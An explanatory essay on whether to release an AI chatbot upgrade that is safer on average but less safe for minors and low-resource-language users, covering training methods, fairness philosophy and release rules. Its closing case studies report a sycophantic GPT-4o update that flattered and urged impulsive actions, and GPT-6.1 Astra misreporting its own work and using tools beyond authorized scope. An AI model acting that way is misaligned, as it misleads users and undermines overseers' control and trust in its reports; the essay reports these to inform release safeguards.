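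These experiments involve opinions and preferences, where groups may want different answers. More recently, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) grouped reasoning problems by difficulty, because frequent or easy problems can dominate an average loss. *TPO* (2026) applied a layered form of DRO to preference training, aiming to make it more reliable across user populations and settings. None of these results shows how much group DRO would lower a chatbot's unsafe rate for teenagers or Amharic speakers.

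### Adding safety examples for neglected groups

More direct evidence supports a simpler remedy, which is to train on examples from the groups that lack them. Safety examples can be hard to produce in other languages because a language model may refuse to translate a harmful prompt. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid this by replacing the harmful words with blanks, translating the harmless template that remains, and filling the blanks in the new language. They turned 2,500 English prompts into more than a million in 44 languages.

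The same template can produce both a harmful and a harmless request. Training on such pairs should teach a model to respond to what a person is asking for instead of refusing every request on a topic. Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on their data made models more resistant to attacks in several languages and reduced unnecessary refusals.

Some training carries over to groups that weren't in the data. Brito and colleagues used DPO to train the small Llama model to refuse hateful requests, leaving out every prompt about Native Americans. Its resistance to those prompts still rose from 32% to 73%. When they left out a type of attack instead, resistance to that attack rose from 6% to 39%. But they didn't test harmless requests, so the model may partly have learned to refuse anything that mentions a minority group.

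Languages can benefit in the same way. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that transfers a model's own safe behavior from high-resource languages to others. The training data included only four of the ten test languages, but the model also became safer in low-resource languages outside that data. Earlier methods mostly helped high-resource languages or those in the training data, and did not adequately protect languages such as Swahili and Javanese.

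Another option, which requires no new training, is to translate each prompt into English before checking whether it is safe. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) warns that translation can change or lose the meaning that makes a prompt dangerous.

### Penalizing new mistakes

Group DRO and extra data aim to make a model safer, without reference to what the old version did. Training can also discourage negative flips directly. The approach in *Positive-Congruent Training* keeps the new model close to the old one, especially on examples that the old one got right. In simplified form:

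total loss = average loss + *λ* × average distance from the old version's output on examples it got right

A larger *λ* prevents more new mistakes but limits how much the new version can improve. A chatbot's developer has to choose carefully which old responses to preserve, because if every refusal counts as safe, the penalty will also preserve the old version's refusals of harmless requests.

An average penalty gives small groups little influence, for the same reason that an average loss does. A developer can instead calculate the penalty separately for each group and minimize the largest one. It can also set a limit for every group:

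minimize the average loss, provided that each group's new loss ≤ its old loss + margin

Training can enforce the limits with adjustable weights, much as group DRO does. A group's weight rises while the group is over its limit and falls while it is under. The limits can use the same margin as the final non-inferiority test, but that test needs prompts that weren't used in training because, as the CelebA results showed, a model can do almost perfectly on a group's training examples and still fail on most of that group's test examples.

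### Updating only the affected group

Retraining the whole model to help one group can make it worse for another. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method for finding which groups a model has become less accurate for and what changed, so that developers can make a narrower repair. SHIFT was designed for models moved to a new setting, such as another hospital, but the same reasoning applies to a new version.

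The user of SHIFT first sets the smallest subgroup size and the smallest decline in results that matter. SHIFT then searches for such a subgroup in one part of the data and tests it on another. It distinguishes a change in the people the model serves from a change in how their characteristics relate to the outcome. If SHIFT finds a harmful change, it searches for a few variables that could explain the change.

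One test used a model trained on census data from Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance. In Louisiana, its accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average and by 19.4 points in a subgroup that included half the people. SHIFT linked the drop to demographic variables. Singh and colleagues then compared retraining the model for everyone with an update limited to the affected subgroup and those variables. In the table, a score of 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

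| | Everyone | Subgroup hurt by the move | Subgroup hurt by full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.2 | 59.0 | Not reported |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Targeted update | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

Full retraining improved the overall score but left one subgroup with predictions that looked worse than guessing. The targeted update did better in every column, but the difference in the last column is uncertain because the 95% intervals are wide and overlap (24.6 to 59.2 for full retraining, 46.8 to 83.6 for the targeted update).

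In another test, a model that predicted hospital readmissions lost accuracy when it was used at a second hospital. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as the most likely reason, and the researchers discovered that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. Correcting the data removed one of the two problems SHIFT had found, without retraining.

### Bias bounties that protect earlier repairs

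Software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose a similar scheme for finding groups that a model serves badly. A participant submits a rule that identifies a group, along with a model that does better for that group. The submitted model shows that the group's cases aren't simply too hard to improve on.

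The organizer checks each submission on data that participants haven't seen and accepts it if the group's share of the data multiplied by the improvement is large enough. From then on, the system uses the submitted model for people in the group and the existing model for everyone else. Overall error falls by that same product.

Groups can overlap, so a repair for one may harm another. A better model for Amharic speakers might be worse for teenagers who write in Amharic, undoing an earlier repair for teenagers. After each change, the scheme compares the current version with all earlier ones on every group that has an accepted repair. If an earlier version was clearly better for a group, the scheme switches that group back to it. It then checks again, since switching back can also cause harm.

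In the invented upgrade, the simplest submission would pair a group with the old version of the model. Serving the old version to both losing groups would lower the average unsafe rate from 2.84% to 2.65%. This avoids the usual trade-off between groups because one set of parameters no longer has to serve everyone. But the system must recognize who belongs to each group, which is difficult for age.

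The scheme still favors large groups. Returning low-resource languages to a 10% unsafe rate has a value of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, but returning minors to 5% has a value of only 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003. If the minimum value were 0.00075, the organizer would accept the repair for low-resource languages but reject the one for minors.

The guarantee against later harm is also weaker for small groups. It caps a group's loss, measured against its best earlier version, at a tolerance, *ε*, divided by the group's share. The minimum of 0.00075 corresponds to an *ε* of 0.001, which allows a loss of 2.5 points for low-resource languages and 10 points for minors. Limiting the loss for minors to 1 point would require an *ε* of 0.0001 and, by the paper's worst-case formula, more than a quadrillion test examples.

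The formula requires so many prompts because it covers any group and any model that participants might submit. For a short list of groups chosen in advance, a developer can test each repair with ordinary non-inferiority tests, which need far fewer prompts.

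## Weighing a gain for most against a loss for some

Suppose the developer of the invented upgrade has confirmed both regressions and can't fix either before launch. The developer must decide whether 19,000 fewer unsafe responses per million conversations for most adults justify 1,900 more for minors and adults who use low-resource languages. More testing won't settle this, because people who agree on every number can still disagree about how much one group's loss should count against another's gain. Philosophers and economists have developed several rules for such conflicts, mostly for decisions about income or medical care. The table applies them to the upgrade.

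| Rule | Old version | New version | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total harm (average unsafe rate) | 4.55% | 2.84% | Release |
| Lowest rate for the worst-served group | 10% | 14% | Holding |
| Extra weight for high rates, power 2 | 22.45 | 14.08 | Release |
| Extra weight for high rates, power 3 | 124.85 | 130.88 | Holding |
| Lowest rate among the worst-served 5% | 9.2% | 12.8% | Holding |
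| Lowest rate among the worst-served 20% | 6.75% | 6.2% | Release |
| At most 15% for every group, then lowest average | Passes | Passes | Release |
| At most 12% for every group, then lowest average | Passes | Fails | Holding |
| No group worse off than before | | Two groups lose | Holding |
| Smallest gap | 6 points | 12 points | Holding |

The rules with extra weight square or cube each group's unsafe rate before averaging. The rules for the worst-served 5% and 20% use CVaR, which here ranks users by their group's unsafe rate and averages the rates for the highest 5% or 20% of users.

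Several rules include a number that someone has to choose, and that choice can change the verdict. The extra-weight rule favors release if the power is below about 2.9 and holding if it is above. CVaR favors holding if it covers less than 14% of users and release if it covers more. Promising "priority for the worst-off" therefore doesn't commit a developer to either decision until it sets the number. If it sets the number after seeing the results, it can get whichever verdict it wants.

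### Counting everyone's harm equally

The simplest rule is to minimize total harm, whoever suffers it. Harsanyi (1975), an economist, supports this rule in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* with a thought experiment in which a person chooses between two societies, with an equal chance of becoming any member of the one chosen. He argues that a rational person would choose the society with the higher average utility, a measure of how much people get of what matters to them. Similarly, someone equally likely to have any one of a million conversations would prefer a 2.84% risk of an unsafe response to a 4.55% risk.

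*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) describes this as one of three arguments that Harsanyi gave for adding up people's welfare. The argument averages utility rather than treating all unsafe responses as equally bad, so a response that encourages suicide counts for far more than a crude joke. With severity included, the upgrade breaks even at the tenfold weight calculated earlier.

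Comparing such different harms on one scale is difficult. Harsanyi infers utility from the risks people are willing to take. For example, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must want the $1,000 very badly. *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2016) recounts Amartya Sen and John Weymark's objection that Harsanyi had not connected this kind of utility to the kind utilitarians want to add up. The dispute has little effect on comparisons between equally harmful responses in English and Amharic, but it matters when a developer must decide how many bad medical answers are as harmful as one response that encourages self-harm.

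The philosopher John Rawls's more basic objection is that adding up welfare lets some people's gains offset other people's losses, which in his view treats the losers merely as a means. Harsanyi replies that treating people as a means involves using their bodies or abilities, whereas the losers in these cases are only denied resources to which they had no prior right. The first part of this reply fits the invented upgrade, because the harm to minors isn't what makes English-speaking adults safer. The second part is less convincing here, because minors already had the protection that the upgrade reduces.

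### Protecting the worst-off

Maximin, the rule of making the worst-off group as well off as possible, favors holding back the upgrade. People often cite Rawls in support of maximin, but he never proposed it for decisions like this.

Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. It applies to a society's economic system and ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. Rawls used "the least advantaged" to mean the lowest income class, such as unskilled workers. A chatbot's worst-served group is a different category, because a person who writes in Amharic may be much richer than an English speaker.

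*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that philosophers also disagree about whether private companies belong to the "basic structure" of society that Rawls's principles govern. Even if companies do belong to it, the principle would apply more naturally to the rules for the whole industry than to each software release.

Harsanyi argues against maximin with examples. In one, a person in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so maximin rules out the Chicago job however small the risk. In another, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. It could restore one to health or give the other, who has terminal cancer, a few more months. Maximin requires giving it to the cancer patient, who is worse off.

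Maximin can also lead to a very bad release decision. Suppose a version lowered the unsafe rate for low-resource languages from 10% to 9.9% and raised every other group's rate to 9%. Maximin would favor releasing it, although the average unsafe rate would roughly double, from 4.55% to 9.04%.

Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not apply to small-scale decisions such as a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi found this reply inept, because the same conflict arises when a country divides its medical budget among hundreds of thousands of patients. But if maximin applies only to a society's basic institutions, a developer can't cite Rawls as support for applying it to a chatbot release.

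The developer also cannot easily rely on the separate idea that a cautious person should prepare for the worst when the odds are unknown. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) stresses that this rule for uncertain choices is very different from maximin as a standard of fairness. In any case, the odds here are not unknown, since the developer has estimates of each group's size and unsafe rate.

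Many people favor giving priority to the worst-off. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked 2,508 people across five studies to choose principles for AI. Those who didn't know their own position chose to prioritize the worst-off more often than those who did. The researchers attribute this to greater concern for fairness, not to attitudes to risk. This is evidence of what people consider fair, but someone can favor helping the worst-off and still think that the loss to others is sometimes too large.

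### Giving extra weight to people who are worse off

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a less absolute rule, the priority view, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Large gains for better-off people can still outweigh small losses for worse-off people. Parfit compares the view to the idea that an extra dollar does less good for someone who is already rich. On the priority view, even an equal improvement in well-being matters less if the person is already doing well.

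A simple way to apply this to unsafe rates is to raise each rate to a power, *p*, before averaging:

score = (share of slice 1 × (unsafe rate of slice 1)^*p*) + (share of slice 2 × (unsafe rate of slice 2)^*p*) + …

With a power of 1, this is the ordinary average. With a power of 2, each point of increase for adults who use low-resource languages counts four times as much as each point of decrease for English-speaking adults, and the gains still outweigh the losses. With a power of 3, each point of increase counts about 16 times as much as each point of decrease, and the losses outweigh the gains. Parfit does not say how much extra weight is right and thinks we have to use our judgment.

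This formula uses a group's unsafe rate, but the priority view is about how well off people are. An English speaker who receives dangerous medical advice may be harmed as badly as an Amharic speaker who receives it, even though English speakers have a lower unsafe rate. The group's rate becomes more relevant if people use the product often. In 50 conversations, a user can expect about seven unsafe responses at a rate of 14% but only one at 2%, so harm is more likely to accumulate for users in the group with the higher rate.

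The priority view gives extra weight to the worse-off of two groups even when both are doing well. If their unsafe rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, a power of 3 makes a small improvement for the second group count four times as much as the same improvement for the first. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, objects to the view partly because it can favor benefits to people who are already well off, and proposes compassion as a better basis for helping the worse-off. A developer could avoid this problem by giving extra weight only to groups whose unsafe rate is above an acceptable level.

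### Making sure everyone has enough

Some philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt (1987), think that what matters is whether everyone has enough. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) proposes a similar rule for machine learning, that every group must reach a minimum level of performance. For a chatbot, this means a maximum rate of unsafe responses for each group.

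Rawls discussed an economic version of this rule, which guarantees everyone a decent minimum and then maximizes average utility. He objected that it allows the better-off to gain at the expense of the worst-off once everyone has the minimum, and that people would keep arguing about where to set the minimum. But he conceded that it was much harder to argue against than maximizing average utility without a minimum.

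Both objections apply to the upgrade. A 15% limit would allow the rate for low-resource languages to rise from 10% to 14%, while a 12% limit would block the release. A developer therefore needs a reason for its limit, such as evidence of how often people come to serious harm at different rates. It may also need a lower limit for minors than for adults.

If neither version meets the limit, the developer needs another way to choose between them. Suppose the limit is 5%. The old version exceeds it for groups that make up 19% of use, and the new version exceeds it for groups that make up 5%, so the new version is better by that count. But if the developer multiplies each group's share of use by how far it is over the limit, the total rises from 0.35 to 0.39 points with the new version, so the old version is better. Which version is better therefore depends on whether the developer cares more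 about how many people have inadequate protection or how inadequate it is.

### Making nobody worse off

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The hypothetical upgrade is not a Pareto improvement, because it makes two groups less safe. Returning to the old version would not be one either, because it would make most adults less safe, so the standard does not rank the two versions. A rule that forbids making any group worse off favors keeping the old version only because it is already in use.

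The rule is also too strict if it applies to every individual. Almost any upgrade produces some negative flips, so hardly any upgrades would pass. Applying the rule to groups' unsafe rates, with a small margin, is more realistic.

It may be most useful for encouraging the developer to look for other options. One is the split from the bias bounty example, which moves everyone to the new version except the two groups that do worse on it. Nobody is then worse off than under the old version. The average is lower than with a full release, but the worst-off group does better and the gap between groups is smaller.

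Only the rule that minimizes the gap would still favor holding, because the gap rises from 6 points to 8. A developer should therefore consider its other options before deciding whose loss to accept.

### Closing the gap by harming someone

A rule that minimizes the gap between groups can reward a developer for making a product less safe. In the old version, the developer could close the gap between English-speaking adults and adults who use low-resource languages by raising the unsafe response rate for English from 4% to 10%. This would add 48,000 unsafe responses per million conversations without helping anyone who uses a low-resource language.

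Parfit called this problem the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, because it would remove an inequality between sighted and blind people. Most people who value equality would not recommend this, since they also care about welfare. But critics deny that it would be good in any respect. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

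Moderate egalitarians, in Parfit's terms, accept an inequality if it makes nobody worse off but may reject one that harms the people who end up with less. Suppose everyone's well-being is at 100. Moderates would accept a change that raised half the population to 200 and left the rest at 100. But they could reject the change if the other half fell to 70, even though total well-being would still rise.

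Parfit (2012) later argued that this does not answer the objection. A moral theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin defends egalitarians against the objection. He thinks an outcome can be bad in one respect without being bad for anyone, as when mass murderers live better lives than saints.

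Another version of egalitarianism avoids the objection by focusing on what we owe people instead of which outcomes are good. On this view, people who are worse off through no fault of their own may have a claim to be raised to others' level, but not to have others made worse off. This suits release decisions well because it gives the developer a reason to fix the model in Amharic but no credit for making it worse in English.

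Levelling down is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts lung cancer but misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can first flag more Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. When more false alarms would be unacceptable, the developer can still reduce the gap by marking some white patients as low-risk, but this misses more cancers among white patients and doesn't help Black patients.

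Many fairness methods narrow the gap between groups partly by making results worse for the group that had been doing better. This happens because they select the most accurate model that gives the groups equal results. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this effect when they tested two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360.

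Blocking an upgrade because it widens the gap can also be levelling down, as in the earlier variation where every group became safer. Blocking the original upgrade is different because it protects minors and adults who use low-resource languages from a loss of safety.

Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that levelling down might be justified as a way to pressure a developer to improve a model for a group it serves badly. They compare this to Benton County, Oregon, which temporarily stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone as part of a campaign to extend marriage to same-sex couples. A developer that delays a release for this reason should be working on a repair and have a good chance of finishing it. Otherwise, the delay keeps a safer model from most users without helping the group it is meant to help.

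### Whether the old version is a fair baseline

Adults who use low-resource languages could complain that the upgrade makes them less safe than before, or that it leaves them without adequate protection. Holding back the upgrade would address the first complaint, but not the second if the old version's unsafe rate of 10% was already too high.

A loss deserves to be taken seriously even if the new level of safety is adequate. Users may have learned to rely on the old version for medical questions and may not know that the new version's answers are less safe. Parents may have chosen the product because of its published safety scores. The developer also causes the new harm by releasing the upgrade, and many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

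However, the old version's rates may not be fair. Otsuka (2025) notes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls judges whether everyone benefits relative to an equal division of income and wealth, not relative to what people currently have. If present holdings result partly from luck and past injustice, using them as the baseline preserves the advantages that luck and injustice produced.

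Safety can be distributed in a similar way. English speakers may have a safer model because more English training data was available, not because they have a stronger claim to protection. Suppose the developer has released the invented upgrade and later builds a version that lowers the rate for low-resource languages from 14% to 6% but raises the rate for English-speaking adults from 2% to 2.2%. The average improves from 2.84% to 2.68%. A strict rule against losses would block this version to protect a small advantage for the group that is already safest.

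Parfit imagines food falling from the sky and landing mostly on a few people. The food isn't theirs just because it landed on them, though an existing agreement might give them a claim to it. By the same reasoning, a group has a weaker claim to a low unsafe rate that came about by accident than to one that the developer publicly promised or told users to expect.

The claim to adequate protection is therefore more basic than the claim against losing protection, and a group that lacks adequate protection should not have to show that the new version made it less safe. The claim against losses still matters as a second safeguard, especially for people who rely on the product and would still be badly served after the change. It is weaker when a well-protected group loses a little so that a badly protected group can gain a lot.

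### The cost of waiting for a repair

Holding back an upgrade also harms people, because most adults keep getting unsafe responses that the new version would have prevented. These people are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them in advance and the harm comes from a product already in use.

Suppose the developer could repair both regressions in a month. The repaired version would have the new version's rates of unsafe responses for most adults and the old version's rates for the other two groups. Compared with the repaired version, keeping the old version for that month would cause 19,000 more unsafe responses per million conversations, while releasing the new version immediately would cause 1,900 more. If the repair takes the same time whether or not the new version is released first, immediate release would cause much less total harm.

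But releasthe model may remove the pressure to repair the regressions. If monthly use stays the same and all unsafe responses are equally harmful, a one-month delay reduces total harm only if an immediate release would leave the regressions in place for more than ten months. A reviewer can therefore ask how quickly the developer has repaired past regressions. A developer that has repaired them within weeks has a stronger case for an immediate release than one that has left similar problems in place for a year.

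The calculation applies only if the new version is better on average for the harms that matter most. It also doesn't justify making the two groups less safe for everyone else's benefit. A developer might offer those groups the old version or add protections while it works on the repair.

### Severity, vulnerability and consent

An upgrade can reduce the number of unsafe responses and still increase serious harm. Suppose one unsafe response in 1,000 causes lasting injury in the two losing groups, compared with one in 20,000 among everyone else. For every million conversations, the upgrade would prevent 19,000 unsafe responses and about one injury among everyone else, but add 1,900 unsafe responses and about two injuries in the losing groups. Total injuries would rise even though unsafe responses would fall by 17,100.

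A developer can withdraw a version within hours, but it can't reverse a death or make someone forget instructions for a weapon. It therefore makes sense to be more cautious about regressions on such harms, particularly if monitoring would detect them only after people had been hurt. But holding the new version back can also lead to deaths, from failures it would have prevented. Harsanyi's example of the flight to Chicago illustrates that the possibility of a terrible outcome can't settle a decision without some estimate of its likelihood under each option.

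Vulnerability can matter for two reasons. A vulnerable person may suffer more from the same response, as when someone with an eating disorder gets advice on fasting. Even a rule that minimizes total harm takes this extra suffering into account. The person may also be worse off to begin with, which on the priority view makes a harm of any given size matter more. A developer should keep these reasons separate when it sets weights. Otherwise, it might raise the weight for minors because they are easily harmed, then raise it again for the same reason and call the second increase priority.

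Consent can make a risk more acceptable if people understand it and have a real alternative. The person who flies to Chicago accepts a risk for their own career, but in the invented upgrade, one group gets the benefit and another bears the risk, usually without being asked. An adult who is told about the regression and can keep the old version is in a better position to accept the risk than a 14-year-old, or someone whose language few other chatbots support. A user's consent can't justify harm to people outside the conversation, such as the target of a defamatory article.

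### When the same group keeps losing

A trade-off that seems acceptable once may be unfair if the same people lose every time. Suppose four groups of equal size all start with an unsafe rate of 12%. Each release lowers the rate by 2 points for three groups and raises it by 3 points for the fourth. If a different group loses each time, every group's rate is 9% after four releases. If the same group always loses, its rate is 24% and the others' rates are 4%. The average is 9% in both cases and falls by the same amount with every release.

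Harsanyi's argument is easier to accept when a different group loses with each new version, because every group ends up safer. If the same group keeps losing, its members may fairly object that they were never going to benefit. Rawls made a related point about economies that guarantee a minimum but otherwise maximize average utility. He argued that if the worst-off see others repeatedly prosper at their expense, they are likely to become resentful and withdraw from public life.

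Users can also leave, which can make the average look better. If half of the adults who use low-resource languages left after the hypothetical upgrade, the average unsafe rate would fall from 2.84% to 2.61% even though the model had not improved. The group would also have less weight in the next decision. To notice this, a developer has to track each group's unsafe rate and share across releases, including those where the group's loss seemed small.

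Minors become adults and move into a better-served group, while someone who writes in Amharic may do so for life. Parfit notes that we can give priority to people who are worse off now or to those who are worse off over their whole lives, and that Rawls and the philosopher Thomas Nagel favored the second. On that view, repeated losses for Amharic speakers are the greater concern if the harms are similar. But a teenager with a lasting injury carries it into adulthood, so the fact that minors outgrow their group is no reason to accept a regression on self-harm.

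## Writing a release rule and acting on it

A developer can settle many of these questions by writing a release rule before it has any test results, when nobody knows which answers would favor the new version. The rule below is for the invented upgrade, and another developer could reasonably choose different numbers.

### The parts of the rule

1. **A floor for every slice.** This is the highest unsafe rate the developer will accept, whatever the average does.
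2. **A non-inferiority margin for every slice.** The margin is smaller where the harm is more severe or the users are more vulnerable.
3. **Triggers for review.** Some findings don't block a release but oblige someone to investigate. Examples are a loss in a slice that wasn't on the list and an expert tester's objection that no test covers.
4. **A named person who decides.** This should be someone whose job doesn't depend on meeting the launch date.
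5. **A written reason for any exception.** The reason carries a date on which the exception ends.

| Slice | Highest rate allowed | Largest rise allowed | Old rate | New rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking adults | 12% | 1 point | 4% | 2% | Passes |
| Adults in other widely used languages | 12% | 1 point | 6% | 4% | Passes |
| Adults in low-resource languages | 12% | 1 point | 10% | 14% | Fails both tests |
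| Users under 18 | 6% | 0.5 points | 5% | 8% | Fails both tests |

The rule blocks a full release. It needs both limits because a slice could get much worse and still be above the floor, or stay below the floor without getting worse.

The stricter margin for minors requires more test prompts. If 5% of grades flip between versions, a margin of half a percentage point takes about 16,000 prompts, compared with 3,900 for a full point.

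The rule also has to apply the same limits to the old version as to the new one. If the limit for low-resource languages were 8%, neither version would meet it, so keeping the old one would need a written exception, just as releasing the new one would.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* offers a partial model for assigning the decision. Under its April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A rule for slices could divide the work the same way, but it should name one person instead of "leadership", so that a specific person has to sign any exception.

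The written reason could take the form of a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI proposes safety cases for training runs and calls them an aspiration for now. An exception for one slice might need only a page stating the size of the loss, why release is still the better choice, how the people affected will be protected, and what finding would end the exception.

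### Options between release and refusal

Failing the rule doesn't oblige the developer to keep the old version for everyone.

| Option | Average | Low-resource languages | Under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version for everyone | 4.55% | 10% | 5% |
| Release the new version to everyone | 2.84% | 14% | 8% |
| Serve the old version to the two losing slices | 2.65% | 10% | 5% |
| Add a filter that stops half of unsafe replies to those slices | 2.52% | 7% | 4% |

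Fixing the model is the most thorough solution, but everyone keeps the old version in the meantime. The retest has to cover every slice and use prompts that the repair team didn't train the model on.

A filter outside the model is faster. To bring the two slices back to their old rates, it would have to stop about 29% of unsafe replies in low-resource languages and 38% of those to minors. The filter in the table exceeds both figures, but a filter is also a model and may work poorly in the same languages as the chatbot. It also blocks some harmless replies. If it stopped 2% of them, adults who use low-resource languages would lose about 690 good replies per million conversations on the service. The developer should therefore test both the model alone and the whole product with the filter on, in each affected slice.

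OpenAI also encourages teenagers to take breaks during long sessions and gives parents tools to manage their children's use. These safeguards don't filter replies, so a content test can't measure whether they work.

### Serving different versions to different groups

Serving the old version to the two losing slices passes the rule without any repair to the model.

Keeping a slice on the old version works only if the service can recognize who belongs to that slice. The age-estimation system from the earlier example detects 80% of minors and wrongly flags 2% of adults. A fifth of minors would get the new version by mistake, so the unsafe rate for all minors would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6%. This is under the floor of 6%, but the rise of 0.6 points is over the margin. The system would have to detect at least 83% of minors, and somewhat more in practice, because the developer has to show that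 the rise is within the margin. The wrongly flagged adults would lose the benefit of the upgrade, but they are few, so the average unsafe rate would still be about 2.69%.

Language is usually easier to recognize than age. With a margin of 1 point, the service could misroute up to a quarter of conversations in low-resource languages. It would still need a policy for people who switch languages during a conversation or write Amharic in Latin letters.

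This solution doesn't work for many slices. Nobody knows at the start of a conversation that it will become a long one about self-harm. If the slice is a category of harm, such as help with weapons, anyone might ask for it, and an attacker can rephrase a request to reach whichever version is easier to fool.

Staff must also maintain the old version by patching newly discovered jailbreaks, updating its safeguards and running the tests. Developers can run two versions at once, as OpenAI did in August 2026, when it kept the July models in Codex but moved ChatGPT to the new ones. But this costs money, and without maintenance the old version may become less safe than the new one.

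People on the old version also miss the new one's other improvements. A doctor who writes in Amharic might get weaker medical help than a colleague who writes in English. Adults should therefore be able to choose the new version after a clear explanation of the risk. The developer should also set a date for when it will stop keeping people on the old version, because without a deadline it has little reason to finish the repair.

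### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a small share of users gets the new version first, and the developer widens the release only if the results hold up. Suppose the invented service has 10 million conversations a day. A full release would add 19,000 unsafe responses a day in the two slices where the new version is less safe, while a first stage with 1% of users would add 190.

That stage would include about 1,000 conversations a day with minors. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8% requires roughly 1,100 such conversations on each version, so about a day would be enough if graders scored every one. If they instead scored a random sample of 10,000 conversations from all users, only about 100 would involve minors, so small groups need a higher sampling rate.

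Showing that the loss is within half a point would take about 30,000 conversations on each version, or a month at this stage. A staged rollout can therefore catch a large regression quickly but takes much longer to rule out a small one. It also doesn't justify exposing a group to a loss the developer has already measured. In the invented upgrade, the first stages should include only the two slices that passed.

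The developer should choose users at random within each stage, so that the two versions serve similar people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Employees are a convenient first group, but they include no 14-year-olds and probably few people who write in Amharic, so a trial among staff could miss harm to these groups.

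### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could endanger people in distress. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision.

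The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before launch, the offline tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives two versions to similar users and compares their reactions, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. It released the update based on the positive test results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

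The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared. Training had rewarded the model partly for users' approval, and the test measured approval again, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well on it. The results were also aggregated, so everyone else's ratings could have hidden even a serious effect on people asking for personal advice. OpenAI acknowledged that personal advice had not been a primary focus.

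The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so releasing the model to only 1% of them would still have reached about 5 million people.

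OpenAI had used tests of deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. It then committed to treating such behavior as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early-access phase and promised to list known limitations when it announces updates, including small ones.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had regressed in two areas:

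- **Deception.** The model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.
- **Scope authorization.** It pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI appears to have delayed the release because of these particular results, not because an average fell. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Jain as saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Both probably come from the same trait, since an agent that works harder to get past obstacles may also get past those that people put there deliberately.

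OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, did so 0% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. If OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra the same test, even a few failures would have counted as a regression from GPT-6 Astra, though the new model might still have been far safer than Sol.

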